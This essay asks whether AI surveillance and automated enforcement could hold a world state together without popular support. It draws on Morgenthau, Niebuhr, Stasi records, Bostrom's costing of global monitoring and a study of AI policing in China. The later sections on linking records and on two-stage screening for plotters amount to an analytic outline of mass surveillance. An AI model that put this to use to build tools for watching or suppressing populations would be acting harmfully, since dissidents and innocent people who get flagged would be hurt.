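# Whether AI-enabled enforcement makes a world state possible without world community

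## What is a world state, and what is a world community?

A world state is a single authority with a monopoly of organized force over the whole world, able to make law and enforce it on individuals. After the Second World War, political thinkers known as realists, including Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr, argued that such a state would need a world community, meaning enough shared loyalty and agreement about justice for most people to support and obey it. They thought only totalitarian force could hold a world state together without such a community, and Morgenthau doubted that this force would last, because it would depend on millions of soldiers and police staying loyal. Artificial intelligence (AI) may reduce that dependence. If machines can watch and compel everyone, a world state might not need a world community.

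### The atomic bomb and the plans for world government

The idea of world government long predates the atomic bomb. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008) traces it back to Dante, who saw world government as a kind of utopia, and to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who expected one to enforce international law some day. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein, the University of Chicago president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson all called for a world state to be created immediately, arguing that nothing else could prevent a third world war with atomic weapons. A law-journal editorial of the period, *Problem of World Government*, listed atomic physicists, Supreme Court justices and radio commentators among the people signing manifestoes, and complained that few of them seemed troubled by how to set up such a government in practice.

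The campaigners' theory, which Emery Reves shared and did much to spread through his writing, was that wars break out wherever separate units of equal sovereignty meet, and stop once a larger unit takes over that sovereignty. The editor Norman Cousins added that fear of the bomb would bring this about by dissolving the old attachment to national independence. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, answered both from the perspective of the Protestant churches, which also wanted world government in the long run. He pointed out that people in 1946 feared the American bomb, or the Soviet one that was likely to follow, rather than war in general, and that this kind of fear divides nations. The thirteen American states had united partly out of fear of Britain, France and Spain, but people under a world government would have no outsiders to unite against.

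Events favoured Fagley's position. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic weapons under international control, failed in late 1946, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued their separate weapons programmes. A Senate subcommittee was still considering motions for world federalism in 1950, but Craig finds that serious discussion of it largely disappeared soon afterwards.

### Who the realists were

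Realists who study international politics start from states' struggle for power and security, and distrust plans that assume it away. The "classical" realists were the generation that dominated the subject in the United States from the late 1930s well into the 1960s. They were a varied group that included, according to Scheuerman's *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, a theologian (Niebuhr), former lawyers (Morgenthau and John Herz) and the politically radical E. H. Carr.

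Most realists today oppose far-reaching reform of the state system, but *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* (Scheuerman, 2010) shows that earlier realists thought a world state desirable in the long run, provided that reformers could build a "supranational society" at the same time. Around 1960, Niebuhr and Morgenthau went further and concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though according to Craig neither could say how to get Washington and Moscow to accept one. The realists who said a world state required a world community therefore wanted a world state themselves, and had good reason to hope that this requirement could be met or was mistaken.

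### State, world state, world community

Morgenthau set out his argument in his 1948 textbook, *Politics Among Nations*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he defined the state as the legal order that determines when a society may use its monopoly of organized violence to keep order and peace. By this definition, the monopoly belongs to the society, and the state is the rules for using it. A world state would be the same arrangement for the whole planet.

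Nothing like a world state exists. The members of the United Nations keep their own armies. The members of the European Union have given up much of their sovereignty, but each still decides its own security and defence policy, and Craig notes that the Union could do nothing to stop Britain from joining the war in Iraq. Some scholars hope to manage the world's problems by strengthening such bodies, which they call global governance. The political scientist Alexander Wendt objects that governance leaves the great powers free to use violence when they choose. A world state would take that freedom away, but it need not do much else. Wendt and Daniel Deudney, another advocate, both imagine one that prevents war and leaves local laws and cultures largely alone. Some writers also use "world government" to refer to governance, but here it means a world state.

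Fagley defined world community as the sharing of common moral principles and experiences across nations. The realists' argument needs a stronger definition, in which a world community exists when people in different nations share loyalties and ideas of justice strongly enough that most of them would support and obey a common government. Shared culture is not enough. Morgenthau observed that the Greek city-states, the cities of Renaissance Italy and the kingdoms of eighteenth-century Europe fought among themselves even though each group shared a culture. Americans still enjoyed Russian culture during the Cold War. A better sign of community would be whether people accept a decision that goes against their own nation because the common government made it.

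A world state held by force is one that relies on surveillance and coercion instead of this support. Whether such a state could exist is a separate question from how bad it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* likewise separates objections about feasibility from objections about desirability, and adds a third kind, that a world government is unnecessary. Judging how bad such a state would be requires exact definitions of totalitarian rule and tyranny. Totalitarian rule allows no organized opposition and tries to control private life and thought as well as public conduct. Tyranny is rule over people who have not consented to it and have no effective way to contest or remove it. Rule by an occupying army that collects taxes but doesn't police what people say at home is tyrannical but not totalitarian.

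### What keeps the peace inside a nation

Morgenthau approached the world state by first considering peace within an ordinary country. Its people belong to rival classes, parties, regions and churches, yet these groups seldom go to war with one another. According to SuperSummary, he explained this by three conditions.

The first is that loyalties cut across groups. A mill owner and a mill hand may quarrel over wages but vote for the same party or attend the same church, and they share a language and an attachment to their country. Because no single quarrel involves every part of a person's life, few people will risk everything to win one.

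Morgenthau's second condition is that people expect justice. Someone who loses a lawsuit or an election will usually put up with the result if the courts or the voting seem fair enough to give them a chance next time.

The last is overwhelming power, which lets society put down a disturbance before it spreads. This power includes the police and the army, but also social pressure from neighbours and colleagues who disapprove.

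So force is one of three conditions, and the government's own force is only part of it. Morgenthau thought the state alone cannot prevent civil war when people have lost faith in justice and neither the law nor the police can control them.

Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, replied that realists gave too much weight to civil war. He took the American Civil War as a prime example of a government using coercion to unify a country whose loyalties had split. Coercion did hold the United States together, but the army that imposed it came largely from states whose people backed the Union. The war is therefore good evidence that a state can survive without the loyalty of everybody in it, but much weaker evidence that one could survive with the loyalty of hardly anybody.

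### Mill's three tests

Morgenthau judged whether a world state could work by using three conditions from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's book on representative government. Mill applied them to the people living under any form of government. They must accept the government, or at least not be so unwilling that they make it impossible to establish. They must be willing to do what keeps it standing, such as defending it when someone tries to overthrow it. And they must do what it requires of them, such as paying a tax or giving evidence against a thief, so that it can serve its purposes.

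Morgenthau answered no to all three questions for a world government. He saw no world society from which one could grow, and he could name things that the peoples of his day would refuse to do. If a world government had counted everyone equally, most of the people it represented would have been non-white. In 1948 much of the United States was racially segregated and European states still ruled large colonies, and Morgenthau judged that racism was too widespread for white people to live under such a majority. Nations would also have had to give up control over trade and immigration. People who favoured world law in general might still refuse to let a world parliament decide who could settle in their own town. Fagley quotes Senator Arthur Vandenberg making a similar point, that neither the Soviets nor the Americans would agree to a world state unless their own country ruled it. Morgenthau concluded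 that there could be "no world state without a world community willing and able to support it".

Speer doubted that Mill would have applied the tests so strictly. Speer argued that Mill wanted a plain answer to three questions and never asked for proof that a fully formed society already existed. He also cited opinion polls taken in the United States and other Western countries from the 1940s to 1963. Depending on the wording, between a large minority and a substantial majority favoured a world government strong enough to keep the peace.

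Those polls do count against Morgenthau on the first test, at least in the West. They are little evidence on the other two, because people could tell an interviewer that they favoured world government without having to pay taxes to it or fight for it against their own country. The polls Speer cites also did not cover the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered as much as anyone's.

### AI-enabled enforcement

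All three of Mill's tests concern what people are willing to do. AI-enabled enforcement means using AI, with few or no human agents, to detect disobedience and to prevent or punish it. This might reduce how much willingness a government needs.

AI surveillance detects violations, as when a roadside camera's software reads the number plate of every passing car and picks out the stolen ones. Automated enforcement prevents or punishes violations, as when a bank's fraud software declines a card at a shop till before anyone at the bank has looked at the payment. The difference matters a good deal for the realists' argument. A police officer still has to stop the stolen car after the camera finds it, but no officer is needed to block the card payment.

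This report uses "enforcers" to mean the soldiers, police, officials and informants through whom rulers compel obedience, and any machines that replace them. Morgenthau's doubt about a world state held by force concerned human enforcers, who can desert, take bribes or change sides.

Machines of this kind would add to the third of his conditions, overwhelming power, but would do nothing directly for cross-cutting loyalties or the expectation of justice. If machines guard the government, Mill's second test, whether people would defend it, may matter less. His third test, whether people will do what the government requires, would matter less for some requirements than for others. Software can block a forbidden payment whether or not the buyer is willing to comply. But a government also needs teachers to teach and engineers to repair the power grid properly, and it can't get them to do so by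 blocking something. For this work it needs some willingness, threats that work, or machines that can do the jobs themselves.

### Gaining control and keeping it

A would-be world ruler must first bring the whole world under a single authority and then keep it there. In the first task, the ruler faces other states, with armies, nuclear weapons and AI systems of their own. In the second, no foreign states remain, and the dangers come from rebellious populations, disloyal enforcers and quarrels among the rulers.

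Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. According to Craig, the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that war on the Soviet Union was the only way to world government, since the powers would never disarm. If the West had fought and won that war, it would still have had to govern the Soviet population, along with everyone else. Fagley warned that tyranny or weakness in a new world state could end in a worldwide civil war as terrible as a war between nations.

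Immanuel Kant, writing in the eighteenth century, feared the opposite, that a world state would be too easy to maintain. When there are many countries, other states can overthrow a tyrant and the tyrant's subjects can flee abroad, but rebels against a world tyranny would have no foreign allies and nowhere to hide. Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for an extreme form of this, where a regime or set of values is so well protected that it could last a very long time.

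If a government used AI to control its own population entirely by machine, we would learn a good deal about keeping control but almost nothing about gaining control of the world, because the government's neighbours would still have their armies.

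## Why did the realists think force alone could not hold a world state together?

The realists wanted a world state in the long run, as Scheuerman showed, though summaries often have them simply denying that one could exist. Morgenthau, at least, did not think the physical means of ruling the world were lacking. In the 1948 edition of *Politics Among Nations* he wrote that "no technological obstacle stands in the way of a world-wide empire", so long as the ruling nation could keep its technical superiority over all others. But he doubted that the people operating the technology would keep obeying orders.

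*Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, a review essay on mid-century realism, says scholars have long been "baffled" that Morgenthau, the founding father of the realist school, hoped for a world state at all. Speer attributed this hope to theoretical confusion. Scheuerman, in *Carl Schmitt and Hans Morgenthau*, finds a related tension in Morgenthau, who insisted that only a world state could limit the destructiveness of modern war yet attacked even modest schemes of global governance.

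The strain need not be a contradiction, because someone can believe that only a world state would end war and also that none of the proposed plans would produce one. As Speer summarizes Morgenthau's view, statesmen would first have to use diplomacy to ease the tensions between their countries. A sense of world community could then form, and only after that could a world government follow. A conqueror would be trying to establish the government before that community existed.

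### What a conqueror could already do in 1948

Morgenthau made his remark about technology in a chapter called "Total War", where he considered why earlier conquerors never ruled the world permanently. He argued that a stable world empire has three prerequisites. Its rulers need central control over their subjects' minds, they need superior force wherever a revolt might break out, and both kinds of control must be permanent and reach everywhere. Earlier empires had not met these conditions, but Morgenthau thought modern technology had made it possible to meet them.

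Morgenthau illustrated control over minds with the example of St. Paul. In the first century messages travelled by word of mouth or by letter, and the Roman government had little better means of spreading its own. Paul could go from city to city and write to the Christians of Corinth and Rome, and when the authorities executed him he left behind disciples who could do the same. Morgenthau then imagined Paul in a modern world empire, whose government would control the newspapers and the radio. It could also refuse to carry his letters or to let him cross a frontier, so hardly anybody would hear him, however persuasive he was.

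The example is about what people hear and has little to do with watching what they do. A government that had silenced Paul might still not know who agreed with him.

Morgenthau's military example was the Madrid rising against Napoleon's troops in May 1808. The French crushed it within a day, but revolt spread through Spain and tied down French armies for the next six years. News travelled about as fast as a horse, reinforcements had to march, and a Spaniard with a musket was not much worse armed than a French soldier. Morgenthau argued that a modern government in Napoleon's position would hear of the revolt almost at once and could soon send overwhelming force, by air if necessary. The rebels could not match that force, and if people knew this beforehand, few would rebel.

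Radio and aircraft made conquest more permanent and extended its reach. Winter, mountains and distance used to give conquered peoples some relief from their conquerors, but these technologies work in winter and across mountain ranges.

Morgenthau allowed that a revolt might still succeed if the rulers blundered, if the rebels got outside help, or if something went wrong within the empire. The Spanish had outside help from a British army under the future Duke of Wellington. Rebels against a world state would have none, as Kant had pointed out, but its rulers could still blunder or face internal trouble, presumably including mutiny. In the Madrid example, though, Morgenthau assumed that the troops would go where the government sent them.

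Two later wars that seem to count against his confidence fall under his exception for outside help. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan had a great advantage in aircraft and communications, and both eventually withdrew without defeating their opponents. But the Vietnamese communists had Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the Afghan rebels had American weapons and a refuge in Pakistan. Neither war shows how a rebellion would fare without foreign help.

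### Feet of clay

Morgenthau returned to conquest in his chapter on the world state, this time as a possible cure for war. According to SuperSummary, he rejected two proposals there, one of which was to federate as the Swiss and the Americans had done. He thought the Swiss owed their federation to circumstances others could not copy, and that the Americans were already one society before they formed a common government.

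The other proposal was to conquer the world. The Roman Empire was an obvious precedent, but in it and similar empires the conquered societies survived, and some changed their conquerors' culture. An empire covering the whole world would have to be, in Morgenthau's phrase, "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay".

Morgenthau compared a world state held together by force alone to a statue with feet of clay. The clay was its enforcers, the millions of soldiers and police who would have to stay disciplined and loyal while ruling people who did not want them there. The image comes from the Book of Daniel, where a king dreams of a huge statue that collapses when a stone strikes its feet of iron and clay.

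Simple arithmetic shows why he expected the force to number in the millions. Countries where most people accept their government fairly ordinarily have one police officer for every 300 people. At that ratio, the world of 1950, with about 2.5 billion people, would have needed more than eight million officers, before counting any soldiers. If the United States had conquered the world and staffed the force from its own population, about one American in eighteen would have had to serve, most of them abroad and many for life.

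The alternative is to recruit from the conquered peoples, who would bring their old loyalties with them. A constable from Lagos would be more reluctant to fire on a crowd there than a constable from Lyon. Rulers can post each recruit far from home, as many empires have done, or set a second force to watch the first. But the second force would also consist of people who need watching.

Morgenthau also called such a state monstrous, and replacing its soldiers with something more reliable would leave it just as monstrous or make it worse.

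### Do the two passages agree?

Morgenthau appears to contradict himself, arguing in one chapter that a nation with the right technology can keep control of the world and in another that a world held together by force is unstable.

The easiest way to reconcile Morgenthau's two statements is to say that the technology was sufficient and the human enforcers were not. In "Total War" he showed that an aircraft can reach a rebellious city faster than a column of infantry, but he assumed a willing pilot. In the chapter on the world state he asked whether the enforcers would be willing. On this reading, the state's survival depends on its human enforcers, and technology might later change that. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, saw the same possibility a generation later when she wrote of robot soldiers.

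Control over minds, which Morgenthau listed among his prerequisites, raises a difficulty for this argument. If a government could shape what all its subjects thought, its soldiers would be loyal and its population would no longer be unwilling, so the state would not rest on a weak foundation. When Morgenthau worried about the soldiers, he must have been assuming that control over minds works only in part.

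Nazi Germany had given him evidence for that. Its government controlled the press and the radio, and it kept most of its soldiers fighting until the country was overrun. Yet a small group of its own officers was still able to threaten it. In July 1944 they planted a bomb under Hitler's conference table, but the bomb failed to kill him and the coup collapsed within a day.

Another possible reading is that Morgenthau had different time spans in mind. In "Total War" he was warning that a conqueror might now attempt what Napoleon could not, and an empire that lasted thirty years would have been enough to justify the warning. In the later chapter he was looking for a permanent end to war, which a thirty-year empire would not provide. This reading does not fully fit his demand that the means of control be permanent, although a government can have permanent access to radio and bombers without always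 having people who will use them for it.

It is also possible that Morgenthau never tried to reconcile the passages, which are in different parts of a long textbook and serve different purposes. The reading that separates the technology from the enforcers still seems the best of the three, because it explains why he conceded so much power to the conqueror's equipment but identified the soldiers and police as the weak point. But this reading is inferred from two passages, which are too little evidence to credit him with a worked-out theory of what would happen if machines replaced the soldiers.

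### Niebuhr on what force cannot do

Niebuhr put the problem more broadly in *The Illusion of World Government* (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949). He based his case on two claims: that people cannot create a government just by drafting a constitution and declaring it in force, and that a government, once it exists, has only limited power to unite a divided community.

He qualified the first of these by saying that tyranny can sometimes impose a government. So he did not claim that a world state was impossible without a world community. He was arguing against the campaigners of the 1940s, who hoped to create a world state by agreement, and he left open the possibility that a tyrant could impose one.

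The second proposition has more to do with force. Niebuhr compared a government's police power to an arm of the community's body. If the body is in pieces, the arm can't put it back together. A world police force would face whole nations that rejected its laws, and it would lack the law-abiding majority that supports a national force.

This is a good argument against expecting the police to create a community, but it is weaker against the possibility of a tyrant ruling the world, because a tyrant may not want a community. A ruler who only wanted the world's peoples to disarm and pay their taxes could leave them disliking each other as much as before. To show that such a ruler would fail, Niebuhr must also claim that a government with only force will run short of power.

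Niebuhr (1942) had made that claim during the war, in the magazine *Christianity and Crisis*. He described political power as a compound in which physical force, whether economic or military, is only one ingredient. He called the prestige a government gains by respecting people's moral aspirations "an indispensable source of power". Some of the idealists he was criticizing did propose a strong international police force, but he complained that they imagined a central pool of power "without asking what tributaries are to fill the pool".

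A police force depends on others for pay, food, recruits and information about where the trouble is. A national force gets these from a population that mostly wants it to exist. A world force could take some of them at gunpoint, but it would then have to use part of its strength to extract them.

In the same article, Niebuhr still held that some dominant power lies at the centre of every society, and he criticized realists who hoped to keep the peace with only a balance among independent nations. One new factor could upset such a balance, as the German air force had just done. He preferred the realists who expected a few great powers to organize the world, though he thought they cared too little about justice. He wanted constitutional checks on those powers, with a voice for smaller nations, because unchecked power at the centre could become a new tyranny.

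Niebuhr's reading of American history shows the same mixture. The campaigners liked to cite the thirteen states as proof that separate governments could agree to merge. Niebuhr replied that the states had given up sovereignty during a desperate conflict, and that many joined with private reservations that led to the Civil War. He wrote that the Civil War was needed to prove that the nation was really one. Force could therefore confirm a union that war and common institutions had already begun. He expected the same of the wartime alliance against Germany and Japan. Its members had made commitments to one another under pressure, and he thought they might extend those commitments afterwards if the need was obvious enough, but the Cold War soon ended that hope.

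Niebuhr's evidence came from governments that relied on people for nearly everything they did, including the use of force. It is strong evidence that such governments need prestige as well as weapons, but it can't show that a government with better tools, which relied on people less, would need prestige as much.

### The argument step by step

Morgenthau and Niebuhr never set out a joint argument in numbered form. Put together, their claims come to something like this:

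1. There is no world community, so most people would not willingly support or obey a world state.
2. A world state without willing support would have to compel obedience.
3. To do so, one authority would first have to gain a monopoly of organized force over the whole world.
4. To keep that monopoly, it would have to find resistance wherever it arose and meet it with superior force.
5. This would take millions of human enforcers.
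6. Without a world community, too few of those enforcers would stay loyal for the state to last.
7. Even with loyal enforcers, a government needs more cooperation than force can supply.
8. So a world state held by force, if anyone managed to set one up, would not last.

Morgenthau and Niebuhr gave separate arguments that force alone could not hold a world state together, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to refute both. Morgenthau's argument depends on the disloyalty of the enforcers, and Niebuhr's on the shortage of cooperation from the wider population. Machines that did the work of soldiers and police would undermine Morgenthau's argument, since a state that didn't need millions of enforcers would have much less to fear from their disloyalty. Niebuhr's argument would still hold unless machines also did the work that the government had needed everybody else to do.

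The claim that there is no world community was a judgment about the 1940s, and could stop being true. It rested on a more general idea, that law needs some likeness among the people who live under it. Scheuerman traces Morgenthau's version of this idea partly to Carl Schmitt, a right-wing German legal thinker who later embraced Nazism. Morgenthau, a German-Jewish refugee, had been arguing with Schmitt since his 1929 dissertation. Schmitt held that law above the level of states can work only where those states have something substantial in common. In a divided world, he thought, "international" law in practice expresses the ideals and interests of particular powers. Morgenthau gave a very similar account of Europe before the twentieth century, where a balance of power and shared values had together kept war within limits.

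If they were right, conquered peoples would see a world state's laws as the conqueror's, however universal the wording, and would resent them. Scheuerman objects that both men were nostalgic about the period between 1648 and 1914, when European states did terrible violence to one another and to the rest of the world. That weakens the historical case that shared values had kept the peace, but it does little to suggest that people would welcome foreign law.

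A government that lacks willing support does not necessarily have to rule by compulsion, because many people resign themselves to governments they dislike. They may do so because resistance is dangerous, or because daily life is tolerable and they have children to raise. Mill's first test allows for such grudging acceptance. A world state that left local customs alone, as Rome often did, might meet much less resistance than one that tried to change them, and so would need less force.

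British India is a serious counterexample to the claim about the enforcers' loyalty. The British held the country with a mostly Indian army, whose soldiers shared neither a nation nor a religion with the people giving the orders. In 1857 much of the Bengal Army mutinied, but other Indian troops, including Sikhs and Gurkhas, helped the British put the mutiny down, and British rule lasted another ninety years. An empire evidently needs only enough loyal units to deal with the disloyal ones, and rivalries among its subjects can help supply those loyal units.

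India is an imperfect test, though, because Britain could draw reinforcements and money from a home country whose government did rest on a community, and because princes, landlords and clerks in India cooperated for reasons of their own. Ninety years is also too short to show that such rule could keep a permanent peace. The case shows that Morgenthau overestimated how much loyalty a state needs, but not that a ruler could do without it.

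### Four obstacles

These steps amount to four practical obstacles to ruling the world by force, and technology might remove some of them but not others.

The ruler has to watch everyone. Morgenthau's rebels in Madrid were in the streets, where any government could see them. A dozen officers planning a coup are much harder to find, and controlling the newspapers won't reveal them. In 1948 a government that wanted to know what people said in private needed informants, who could lie, settle private scores or warn their friends. Watching the population therefore increased the number of people the ruler had to trust. A machine that could follow private conversations would reduce that number, and could also be used to watch the soldiers and police.

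A ruler who can watch the enforcers still has to trust them. The ruler may know that a regiment is discontented but have no other regiment to send against it. Machines that could fight and make arrests would remove the need for the regiment, but the ruler would still have to trust whoever builds, repairs and commands the machines. That might be a few thousand people instead of several million. It is not obvious that the smaller group would be easier to keep loyal, because each person could do far more damage.

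The ruler also needs enough human support to keep the state and the economy running. This is Niebuhr's problem of the tributaries, and it would exist even if every soldier always obeyed. A guard can make a farmer plough a field, but will have more trouble making an engineer report a design fault that nobody else has noticed.

None of this matters until one authority gains a monopoly of force. Morgenthau included this condition in his remark about technology, which held only if the ruling nation kept its superiority. When his book came out in 1948, only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

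## Can AI watch a whole population?

A world state held together by force would have to find resistance before it spread. The secret police forces of the twentieth century could not do this thoroughly, because they could collect more letters, calls and reports than their staff could review. AI has removed most of that limit, at least where people carry phones and pay by card. It has done much less to help rulers learn what frightened people really think.

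### More letters than readers

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, probably came closer than any other secret police force to watching a whole country with human staff. The German Federal Archives' handbook on the ministry, *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, lists 91,015 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened. East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so the Stasi had one employee for about every 180 of them.

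The world now has about 8.2 billion people, five hundred times as many as East Germany had. A world Stasi with the same ratio of staff to population would need about 45 million full-time employees. Only about half of them would do secret police work, even broadly defined, because 49 per cent of the Stasi's employees guarded buildings, typed, ran supplies, trained or did other supporting jobs.

The Stasi also had about 189,000 informants in 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) credits the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs with that figure and gives the earlier estimate as 174,000. Based on the newer figure, a world Stasi would need nearly 95 million informants. Staff and informants together would number about 140 million, more than the population of Japan.

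Dictators have ruled with far fewer officers per person. At the height of Stalin's terror in the 1930s, the Soviet secret police had roughly one officer for every 5,800 people, which would be 1.4 million officers for the whole world. Stalin made up for thin coverage with mass arrests, including those of many people who had done nothing. The 45 million figure is therefore an estimate of what careful watching by hand would take, and a cruder ruler might manage with fewer.

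Even the Stasi could read and hear only a small part of what it could intercept. By the late 1980s it could tap at most 4,000 telephone calls at once inside East Germany, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, but it had far too few staff to evaluate them. Its postal department, with about 2,000 people, had machines that steamed letters open and resealed them, and the Leipzig office alone could run up to 1,000 letters through them in a shift. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one reader got through about 800 items a day, or one every 36 seconds. The Bundesarchiv doubts that anyone could have kept up that pace.

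The Stasi usually had to suspect people before it could listen to them, so a plotter nobody suspected had a good chance of going unheard. It tapped telephones only for particular people or numbers, and it picked out letters by the address, the handwriting or the look of the envelope.

Hiring more people was the obvious remedy, and the Stasi more than doubled its staff between 1968 and 1982. In 1983 its minister, Erich Mielke, tried to stop the growth, partly because East Germany was short of money. He also told his personnel officers that such a large staff increased the security risks.

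### Listening first and suspecting afterwards

If the dozen officers from the earlier example met weekly in a flat to plan their coup, the Stasi would have needed an informant in the group to hear them, or a microphone in the wall and a reason to put it there. AI makes several stages of this surveillance easier, some more than others.

Collecting data is the part of mass surveillance that needed AI least. Phones log their own positions, shops and banks record payments, and cameras cover many streets, mostly for reasons unrelated to politics. A government can demand or buy these records.

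Identification software can link the recordings to particular people by matching a face outside the flat to an identity photograph, a number plate to an owner, or a voice to an earlier call. It can search millions of faces, while a human guard might recognize a few hundred.

Linking records would probably expose the officers. Each man's behavior looks ordinary by itself, but together their phone positions, service records and leave requests show that twelve men who once served in the same regiment have started to spend the same evening at the same address. The Stasi kept its information on paper cards for much of its history, and a clerk had to know which card to look for.

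In the last few years, AI has improved most at understanding speech and text. Older software could search for words such as "coup", but careful people avoided them. A language model can process a transcript of a whole evening's conversation and flag that somebody asked three times who holds the keys to the armoury. It can do this for a million conversations, in any widely spoken language, without a human listener for each one. A government with such a model no longer has to choose in advance whose calls to examine.

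The last stage is choosing whom to act against, which is a separate problem from acting against them. Software can rank people by how suspicious they look, but someone has to decide what counts as suspicious and how high a score should justify sending the police.

### What watching everyone would cost

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of monitoring everyone in the world, as a possible way to stop individuals from using cheap weapons of mass destruction. Everyone would wear a device around the neck that continuously transmitted video and sound. AI would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer through the device or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output.

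The arithmetic still roughly holds. At $140 a person, watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of current world output. But Bostrom's $140 was a supposition about where falling prices might lead, not a quote for a working system. It comes to 1.6 cents an hour, which would have to cover the device, transmission, storage, analysis and officers.

The number of officers needed depends almost entirely on how often the software raises an alarm. If each wearer set off one ten-minute review a year, about 760,000 full-time officers could handle the work. If each wearer set off one a week, it would take nearly 40 million, which is again close to the Stasi's ratio of officers to people.

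For the same $1.15 trillion, a world government could instead hire the 45 million staff of a world Stasi at about $25,000 each. So money was never the main obstacle to watching the world with human staff. The wearable system, by contrast, would listen to everyone all the time, and if its false alarms were rare, the ruler would have to trust fewer than a million people to run it.

A real ruler would probably start with phones rather than the collars in Bostrom's system, since most adults already carry a microphone and location tracker that they bought themselves. Monitoring calls, messages, movements and payments would reveal less than the collars would, but it would cost much less, and the government wouldn't have to make several billion people wear something they hated.

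### What governments have already done

The best measurement of whether AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of what local governments bought with a database of unrest that draws on news reports. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

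Police forces bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest. That makes it hard to tell whether the AI worked, because the places with the most AI also had the most unrest. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely protests are, especially on days when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. The economists predicted how much unrest the weather should cause in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. Then they checked whether the prediction was less accurate where the police already had more AI.

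An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial-recognition AI cut the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by half. High-resolution cameras without the AI made no clear difference, which fits the Stasi's experience that recordings are of little use without someone to go through them. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't only reflect richer or better-run local government.

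Police departments that bought the AI hired fewer new officers a year later, and more of those they did hire worked at desks. This is some evidence that the AI was replacing patrols.

The police didn't control the weather, but they did choose where to buy AI, and those places may have differed from others in ways the study's checks missed. The result for AI without cameras is also statistically marginal in two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues ran, and they say they don't believe AI is the main reason for China's stability. The larger problem in applying the study to a world state is that it counted unrest visible enough to reach the news, in a country with plenty of human police to break it up. It shows that AI helped an established government keep crowds off the streets. It has little bearing on whether AI could find twelve officers in a flat, and its data end before language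 models were of much use to the police.

More recent evidence covers more kinds of system but measures less. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six that governments have put into use:

| System | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | reads the number plates of passing cars |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | compare faces in the street with a police watchlist |
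| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | picks out welfare applications for investigation |
| Lavender | Israel | marks people in Gaza as suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | combines data on people in Xinjiang and flags some for the police |
| Sfera | Russia | recognizes faces in the Moscow metro |

The systems range from a van that looks for wanted burglars to a list of people to bomb, but Sania and colleagues found some of the same features under democratic and autocratic governments. Officials took data the state had gathered for ordinary administration and used it for law enforcement or political punishment. Rules that required human oversight often had little effect because the people using the systems did not follow them properly.

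Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes similar practices in the United States. Authorities have identified protesters with the face-recognition tools Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify, and Palantir's software can combine government and commercial records on a person. The article is an opinion essay that relies on other people's reporting, so it is better evidence that the tools exist than of how often anyone uses them against dissent.

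Linking records, the stage that would have exposed the officers in the flat, is already routine, which could give a would-be world ruler some encouragement. But Sania and colleagues chose systems with public documentation in English. They studied how governments built and ran these systems and did not measure how many of the right people the systems found. None of the six covers a whole country's private life. Xinjiang comes nearest to total surveillance of a population, and China recruited large numbers of police there while installing the technology.

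### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Suppose one person in 100,000 is plotting against the world state, or 82,000 people in all. Suppose also that an AI system flags 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Because plotters are so rare, the system would still flag far more innocent people than plotters.

| | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
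| World population | 82,000 | 8.2 billion |
| Flagged by the system | about 81,000 | about 8.2 million |
| Flagged again by a second, independent test | about 80,000 | about 8,200 |

After the first test, a flagged person has about a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter. In a country with working courts, that would be a reason not to arrest anyone just because the system had flagged them. A regime indifferent to innocence could arrest all 8.3 million people flagged, or 0.1 per cent of its subjects, and fewer than a thousand plotters would escape. The world's prisons already hold about 11 million people, and the Soviet Union around 1950 had more than 1 per cent of its population in camps and prison colonies.

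Indifference to false arrests becomes more dangerous for the state if the screening is repeated. If the system checked everyone once a month and its mistakes fell at random, about 11 per cent of innocent people would have been falsely arrested at least once after ten years. People would start to doubt that obedience protected them, and those who expect to be arrested anyway have less reason to stay out of a plot. Most would also have a relative or friend to avenge.

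A calculating ruler would therefore use the first list only to decide whom to watch more closely. As the table shows, a second test as accurate as the first would cut the number of innocent people on the list to about 8,200, a tenth of the number of plotters. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Both may flag a farmer as a bomb-maker because he buys a lot of fertilizer and argues with the local governor.

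People could also check the flags. An investigator who cleared five cases a day would get through about 1,100 in a year. If the system screened the world every month, checking every flag would take about 90,000 investigators, about as many people as the Stasi employed to watch East Germany alone. They would rely on AI to choose the cases, but the world would still need far fewer investigators than it would without AI.

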